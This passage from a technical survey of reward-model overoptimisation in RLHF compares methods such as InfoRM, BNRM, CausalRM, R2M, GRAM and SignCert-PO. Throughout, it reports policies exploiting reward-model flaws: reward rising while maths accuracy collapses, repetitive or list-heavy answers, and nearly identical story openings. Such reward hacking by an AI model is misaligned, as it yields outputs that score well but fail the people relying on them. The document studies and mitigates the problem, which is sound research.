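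On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM did worse against a single ordinary reward model with a KL penalty than against the ensembles. The policy trained with that reward model and penalty beat InfoRM's by 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 27.3% to 25.1% with Llama3-8B. The ensembles apparently had no KL penalty, which may partly explain InfoRM's large leads over them.

InfoRM's accuracy gains were smaller. Across the four base models, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points and RM-Bench accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

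### Detecting overoptimisation as outliers

The bottleneck can also help detect overoptimisation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to flag answers with known signs of it, such as excessive caution, repetition or straying from the question. In InfoRM's latent space, most of the flagged answers were far from those the policy wrote before reinforcement learning.

The 2024 paper measures this with the Cluster Separation Index. The index groups the trained policy's answers into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy. It then multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results. With 90 answers in a cluster 0.5 away and 10 in a cluster 20 away, the index is 45 + 200 = 245, mostly from the smaller, distant cluster. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700,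 when the outliers appeared.

The 2025 paper replaces the index with a statistical test. Let μ be the average latent vector of the starting policy's answers and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much the latent numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer with latent vector z is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated latent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 0.5 from the average in the first has D² = 0.25, while one 0.5 from the average in the second has D² = 25. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them should have D² above 9.2, so the test flags only the second answer. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, and a sudden rise in it suggests that training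 should stop.

The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. The policy then maximises

average of [ r − γ · D ]

The usual KL penalty depends on token probabilities, so it can discourage even a harmless change of wording. The latent penalty allows different wording if the reward model's latent vector stays in a familiar region. With Llama2-7B and InfoRM, the policy trained with the latent penalty beat the one trained with a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts, but only by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness prompts. The latent penalty also reduced the overoptimisation that remained on harmlessness data, where InfoRM's win rate had declined late in training.

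An outlier is an answer unlike the starting policy's, so an exceptionally good answer could be one. The test can also miss errors. If the starting policy already writes too many lists, more lists won't look unusual. If the bottleneck has discarded the information that would reveal an error, the answer's latent vector will look normal. GPT-4 checked for known kinds of overoptimisation, so its agreement with the test doesn't show that the test would detect a new kind.

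### Building the score from non-negative factors

Duan and colleagues address a similar problem with the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM). An ordinary head adds and subtracts thousands of features, so a score of 1 might be the sum of 50 and −49. BNRM builds its score from factors that can only add to it:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K, with every θ and Φ at least zero

The vector θ measures how strongly each factor is present in an answer, and Φ contains the factors' weights, which are the same for all answers. Suppose an answer has θ = (2, 0, 1) and the weights are Φ = (0.5, 3, 0). Its score is 1, all from the first factor. If the third factor represents bullet points, they don't affect the score because their weight is zero.

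Both θ and Φ have probability distributions instead of fixed values. Training maximises

average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) − η · KL(θ ‖ prior) − η · KL(Φ ‖ prior)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. The researchers chose gamma priors to keep most factors near zero. They found that η = 0.00001 works well. At that value, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats changes the objective by only 0.01. The network's activation function can also set factors to exactly zero, and may produce more of the sparsity than the priors do.

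Duan and colleagues compared their method with GRM and an ensemble, which Hong and colleagues did not do. All the models in this table learned from the same 40,000 preference pairs.

| Reward model | HHH-Alignment, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | HHH-Alignment, Gemma-2 2B | RewardBench, Gemma-2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 64.5 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Ensemble | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 |
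| GRM | 78.7 | 66.8 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| InfoRM | 83.9 | 71.2 | 83.9 | 79.2 |
| BNRM | 83.6 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| BNRM with GRM's text loss | 82.4 | 71.8 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

BNRM beat GRM and the ensemble in every column. Its lead over GRM on RewardBench with Gemma 2B was 5.7 points, but would be only 3.0 against GRM's single-vector version. InfoRM did about as well as BNRM with the older Gemma model. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

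BNRM's effect on length bias is less clear. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. But BNRM still scored the worse answer higher in most of these pairs. Its published averages imply that it got only about 36% of them right, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model. Its overall RM-Bench accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary model, and almost all of that difference came from an 11-point gain on safety questions.

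The published gains for policies also need correcting, because the averages printed for the starting models don't match their individual scores. The paper reports that PPO with BNRM raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one Llama model and 6.6 points for another, but recalculating the starting averages gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 72.0. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so it may instead have learned to answer in the expected format. For the second Llama model, four of the five competing reward models produced policies with a higher average than BNRM's.

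Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. On average, they preferred the BNRM policy's answer 51% of the time and the starting model's 31%. This is some evidence that the training improved the policy, but training with an ordinary reward model might have improved it too.

### Separating relevant and irrelevant factors

CausalRM keeps irrelevant information in a separate part of the representation, whereas a bottleneck discards it. The method, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits each hidden state into two sets of latent numbers. The causal set should contain what makes people prefer an answer, and the non-causal set everything else, such as length and style. The reward head receives only the causal set. (Yang, Yang and colleagues are a different group from the one that developed GRM.)

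The main training loss combines several terms:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + bottleneck penalties on both parts + reconstruction error − λ · adversary's loss

The reconstruction error measures how accurately a small network can rebuild the original hidden state from the two parts together, which prevents the model from discarding information. The adversary is another small network that predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part alone. It is trained to reduce its loss, while the encoder is trained to increase that loss by removing information that predicts preferences from the non-causal part.

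The method separates features that predict the labels from features that don't, so a misleading clue can still end up in the causal part. For example, if longer answers usually win in the training data, the adversary can use length to predict the labels. Training then pushes the encoder to remove length from the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term encourages it to keep length in the causal part, where the reward head can use it.

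Even so, CausalRM was robust to a misleading cue. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts was lower than for models trained on unaltered data, by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. The adversary doesn't explain this result, because the phrase predicted the training labels very well. The bottleneck may be responsible, since InfoRM also has one and was the next most robust method.

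For mathematics, Yang, Yang and colleagues could check the policy's final answers against known solutions instead of relying on a learned judge. GoalRM is an earlier method that trains hidden states to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The first two columns give averages for the benchmarks used in training, and the last gives the average for five others.

| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Policy accuracy, unfamiliar benchmarks |
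| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

InfoRM ranked pairs of solutions nearly as well as the ordinary reward model, but PPO against it made the policy 19 points worse than at the start. The reward kept rising as the number of correct answers fell. InfoRM's developers had tested it on dialogue and summaries, so the settings that suited those tasks may have been wrong for mathematics. The researchers may also have tuned InfoRM less carefully than their own method. The collapse still shows that a bottleneck doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation.

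In dialogue tests judged by a Qwen model, CausalRM's policy beat InfoRM's by 45.5% to 16.9% on familiar prompts and by 38.7% to 19.5% on unfamiliar ones. The main experiments don't compare CausalRM with GRM or an ensemble.

### Updating the reward model with the policy's hidden states

All these reward models stay fixed while the policy changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that this is the problem, because the policy gradually moves to answers the reward model has never seen. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's own hidden states for each answer. An attention layer selects information from these states and combines it into a vector h_policy. The reward head then uses

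h_final = (1 − ω) · h_policy + ω · h

where h is the reward model's own hidden state. The weight ω starts at 1, so the scores initially come from the ordinary reward model. It falls to 0.5 halfway through training and continues down to a minimum set by the developer.

After each policy update, R2M also updates the attention layer and the reward head. It takes several answers to the same prompt and treats the one with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The loss is

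(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · entropy of the scores

with α = 0.3. For the second term, R2M rescales the scores of each group of answers to a standard spread and converts them into probabilities. The entropy is lowest when one answer stands well above the rest. Huang and colleagues added this term because the scores became too similar late in training.

Updating the model this way needs no new human judgements and leaves most of the reward model frozen. But the labels come from scores that may be wrong. Suppose a useless list gets the highest score in its group, 2.5, and a good answer gets the lowest, 1.5. R2M then labels the list as preferred and trains the reward model to widen the gap. The policy's hidden states may contain information that could correct some errors, but these labels don't train the reward model to use it.

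Adding R2M to RLOO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2–8.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate by 2.9–6.1%. The smaller gain after the adjustment suggests that longer answers account for part of the improvement. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose by 6.3%. The baselines include a frozen version of R2M and a reward model that updates only its head, but not GRM or an ensemble.

### Scoring with the language-model head

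Wang and colleagues' full method, GRAM, builds on their letter-predicting model, which uses the language-model head to choose the better of two answers. GRAM has no new reward head, so it avoids the problem that motivated GRM, where a new head's random starting weights distort the hidden states.

GRAM trains in two stages. First, the model learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then learns to predict the letter of the better answer. The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. With Z_A and Z_B as the model's raw scores for the two letters, and A as the preferred answer, the loss is

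−log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + 0.1 · (Z_A − Z_B)

Label smoothing adds a penalty for wide score gaps to the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting loss is lowest when the gap is log 9, about 2.2, so training does not push the scores further apart than that. This limits the gap within each pair, which BSR doesn't do directly.

To score a single answer, GRAM compares it with a reference answer generated by a language model. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities that the new answer is better. The score can't exceed 1, so a policy gains almost nothing more once this average is close to 1. But the policy still has an incentive to exploit GRAM's errors. If GRAM wrongly rates a useless list as almost certainly better than the reference, the list still earns close to the maximum score.

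With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 400,000 preference pairs, GRAM scored about 85% on RewardBench, 5 points more than a plain letter-predicting model without the first stage or label smoothing. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, an ordinary reward model did better than the plain letter-predicting model, so predicting a letter seems to help only on unfamiliar data.

### Why one fix may not cure another fault

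Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, one for an answer's correctness and one for its length. Each of these three reward models has a different fault:

- The first ignores length, but the hidden states of unfamiliar answers are three times too long. An unfamiliar answer with a correctness of 0.5 scores 1.5 and beats a familiar one that scores 1. Removing the length feature wouldn't help.
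- The second has hidden states of the right size, but its head gives length as much weight as correctness. Shrinking every hidden state by half would halve the scores without changing their order.
- The third also ignores length, but fine-tuning has damaged its correctness feature, which no longer responds to errors in computer code. Neither smaller norms nor a filter for irrelevant details would restore the missing information.

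The methods overlap in their effects. InfoRM's bottleneck penalises large latent values as well as unnecessary details, so it could also reduce overconfidence. GRAM avoids a new head, but it also limits score gaps and trains on additional text. So even if a method improves the reward model, the diagnosis that inspired it may still be wrong.

Combining methods gives some evidence about whether they fix different faults. Adding GRM's text loss to BNRM lowered accuracy in three of the four columns of the comparison above, which suggests that the text loss adds little when BNRM's factors are already used. InfoRM and ensembles seem to complement each other better. On helpfulness prompts, Miao, Zhang and colleagues found that InfoRM alone beat an ensemble of ordinary reward models by 19 percentage points, while InfoRM combined with an ensemble beat the same ensemble of ordinary models by 33.

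## How far do these tests predict real training?

The evidence for these methods is mostly gold scores, accuracy on labelled pairs, and win rates judged by other language models. Developers want to know whether people will prefer the policy after full-scale training, which is a slightly different question.

### What a gold model can miss

As in the ensemble experiments, the tests can't detect the gold model's biases when that model also supplies the training labels. The choice of gold model can also hide other errors. Researchers usually make it much larger than the proxy because, as Coste and colleagues explain, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Yang and colleagues did this for only one of the two proxies in their tests of GRM. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and so was the larger proxy. That proxy was big enough to represent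 everything the gold model had learned, and both started from the same kind of model, so they may misjudge the same unfamiliar answers.

A reward model's base model affects how it ranks answers. *RewardBench 2* collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they were trained on.

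Using a proxy and a gold model from the same family could favour GRM in particular, because its text loss preserves pretrained features. A Mistral proxy trained with the text loss may stay closer to a Mistral gold model than an ordinary Mistral proxy does, and some of that agreement could come from shared biases. But GRM also beat the ordinary reward model when both were based on Gemma 2B, so a shared family can't explain its whole lead.

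A gold model from another family would remove this doubt, but the proxies would still pick up its biases from the labels. Detecting those biases requires a second judge that supplied none of the labels, ideally a human one. Collecting enough human judgements would be expensive. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split takes about 800 comparisons (for an 80% chance of a significant result), so testing five methods at ten points in training would take 40,000. A cheaper compromise is to draw the curves with a gold model and have people compare only the policies at each curve's peak and at the end of training.

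### Does accuracy on pairs predict the trained policy?

*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's score on its benchmark largely predicts how well the model does in best-of-n sampling. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. Its developers tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the models' average scores on the benchmark and their average scores on the seven tests was 0.87.

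Best-of-16 is light optimisation, though. It moves the policy only 1.8 nats from the reference, whereas some reward models in Yang and colleagues' tests began to fail at about 4 nats. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how well a reward model chooses among ordinary answers.

Benchmark scores were much less informative for PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preferences reached 60.3. PPO came close to DPO with any decent reward model that shared the policy's base model and training prompts. With a reward model built on a different base model, PPO often failed to improve the policy, even if the reward model was among the benchmark's best. The PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, across several training settings. A reward model that fails late in training is therefore still scored at its peak, so this experiment can't show which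 reward models resist overoptimisation.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy quality, and finds that equally accurate reward models can train different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

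Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for the cause in how benchmarks choose their answers. They studied mathematics, where correctness serves as the true score. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the true score and to the proxy score, and calculated

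γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-score curve

A γ of zero means the curves coincide. Suppose the true score is d(1 − 0.25d), as in the earlier example, and the proxy score is d. Then γ is 0.5 if the test stops at d = 2, but 2 if it continues to d = 4.

Measuring γ requires more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so the researchers looked for a small benchmark that would predict it. They tried 16 benchmark designs with two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score accounts for.

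| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One written by a person | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
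| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicts almost nothing. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while those from the unaligned GPT-4 tend to be wordy, so a reward model can tell them apart by style. This weakens some of the evidence for GRM, because these pairs belong to the reasoning category, which supplied most of GRM's RewardBench gain with Mistral 7B.

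The fifth design imitates RM-Bench, the benchmark used to test BSR, InfoRM and BNRM for length bias. It does better than the first design but much worse than one with answers from several models. In a smaller test of nine reward models on safety prompts, those with higher RM-Bench scores tended to have worse best-of-n results.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis with a gold model in place of correctness. Every r² stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value for the Llama policy and within 0.11 for the Mistral policy. This is good evidence that a gold model can stand in for correctness, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose this gold model because it was the best of their reward models at picking correct solutions, and open-ended dialogue has no correct solutions on which to base that choice.

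The designs that predicted γ best weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. With only 14 reward models, that difference could be chance. It may also arise because γ comes from best-of-n, where a single overrated answer can spoil the result. PPO learns from all the answers it samples, so the average comparison matters more.

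### When removing one bias strengthens another

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours long answers and subtracts a penalty for length. The policy will write shorter answers, but it may also change in ways that nobody checks. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group, and used the reward

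reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used four seeds for each penalty weight, λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

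The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. That fits the rise in confidence, but the rise is small, and the explanation doesn't obviously account for a 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may leave the model less room to work out or recall a fact, in which case the penalty was too strong.

A small calculation shows how one bias can feed another. Suppose that under the reference policy, length and confidence are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because hedged answers are longer. The reward model gives both a weight of 1, and β = 1. The optimal policy then shifts the average confidence by

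1 · (weight on confidence) − 0.5 · (weight on length) = 0.5

If the developer sets the weight on length to zero, the shift in confidence doubles to 1, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the reference policy, the shift would be 1 both before and after the correction. The corrected reward model is the same with either reference policy, so it would get the same score on any fixed set of answers.

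Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four reference policies and show that the same correction can succeed, succeed with a side effect, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect, depending on the policy. No benchmark with fixed answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. This limit applies to RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and the accuracy scores of RM-Bench.

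They also prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the trained policy's true quality and all its unwanted features. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to know which features to measure, and a check of length, confidence and flattery would miss any other unwanted feature.

Published corrections show the same gap between benchmark and policy. The researchers retested a correction that removes the overall trend between length and score, using best-of-n with five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before. For one of the five, accuracy on grade-school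 maths fell by 3.6 points.

In a survey of 30 published bias corrections, none had been tested thoroughly enough to rule out substitution, and 13 had no measurement of the trained policy's true quality. It is also unclear whether substitution occurs with the hidden-state methods. For instance, the policy trained with BSR wrote much shorter answers, and a test of its confidence would show whether it had also stopped hedging.

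### Do the fixes still help with a KL penalty?

Neither set of PPO tests on GRM included a KL penalty, so they don't show whether GRM still helps when one is used. For other methods the evidence is mixed. Coste and colleagues' ensembles did best with a small penalty, but on harmlessness prompts an ordinary reward model with a penalty beat InfoRM. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained with their more robust reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary one. That is close to the 57–58% that Zhang and colleagues' results imply for GRM.

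A cleaner test comes from a method that leaves the reward model alone and changes how the policy uses it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that GRPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. They call the difference from the average the advantage, A. They then calculate how far the reward head would have to move to flip its sign:

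Δ = |A| / (distance between the answer's hidden state and the group's average hidden state)

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but one hidden state is 2 from the group's average and the other is 10 away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first answer keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely. The method therefore reduces or reverses the effect of high scores for answers whose hidden states are far from the group's average. It sets ε so that a fixed share of each batch gets a negative weight, however accurate the reward model is.

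The gold models judged the policies against reference answers, with these win rates in per cent:

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

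The gold models came from different families than the proxies, which avoids the main weakness of the GRM tests. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because its members were smaller than the single reward model, although larger members didn't help with Pythia 1B. The researchers also tuned every method with gold scores on the evaluation prompts, which developers can't do in practice.

They then varied the KL penalty for the Pythia policy. At β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the GRPO variant with the same penalty. They had tried penalties up to 0.2 for the GRPO variant, so a stronger penalty alone probably wouldn't have matched SignCert-PO. Early stopping wouldn't have either, because the variant's highest gold score during training was still below SignCert-PO's final one. So the KL penalty and the reweighting both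 helped. SignCert-PO's benefit shrank as the proxy was trained on more preference data.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show why some restraint is needed even with a good reward model. They assume only that the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If the true reward is the worst one consistent with this, the trained policy's gain over the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

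ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the policy's gain in proxy score, also in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference policy. With ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 if χ² = 2, but −0.4 if χ² = 5. The same proxy gain is safe if the policy reaches it by a small change and unsafe if it takes a large one.

The χ² of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no two answers tie. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 is guaranteed to help whenever the correlation ρ exceeds about 0.42. For best-of-405, the most that Yang and colleagues used, the same guarantee requires a ρ of about 0.98, higher than anyone can expect from a learned reward model. Best-of-405 often works without the guarantee because real errors are rarely the worst possible.

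Liu, Sun and Zheng train policies to maximise this guaranteed gain. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from ORPO, an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. Their average returns were also higher across a wide range of correlations, which is more informative because the training objective targets the worst case.

### Checkers and AI judges

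Developers don't always train against a Bradley-Terry reward model. They also commonly get rewards from AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking. A checker makes a learned reward model unnecessary for many mathematics and coding problems, although a policy can still guess the right answer and invent the reasoning. Distillation and hidden-state regularisation therefore matter most for writing, advice and other work that no program can check. Researchers at Google and NVIDIA have published several of the methods described above, but this doesn't show that either company uses them to train its products. The policies in this section's experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

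Some AI judges write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers, while some, such as GRAM, only predict a letter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning closes the gap between proxy and gold scores. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes. They used it to label data for smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which gave only the verdict. They then used each judge to train policies through online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new pairs and learns from the judge's choices.

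The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But policies trained with verdict-only judges scored better under the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons. These policies had an average lead of 126 Elo points at the peak, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

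In one run, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to 803 points, then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained with the original Qwen3 model, which had not been trained as a judge, had reached 542. Accuracy predicted policy quality poorly even among checkpoints of the same judge. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

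These results don't prove that reasoning is harmful, because the verdict-only judges were trained with supervised learning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. The gold model also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare the best policies, it preferred the one trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

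A larger judge helped more reliably. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. A weak KL penalty also helped in this setup. With a verdict-only judge, the smallest β that the researchers tried, 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 points, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. The best penalty therefore depends on the judge and the length of training, and a value that prevents collapse in one experiment may prevent most of the possible improvement in another.

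The gold ratings also didn't capture an obvious flaw. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. A person reading a dozen of the stories would notice the repetition, but the gold model can't detect it because it compares only two stories at a time.
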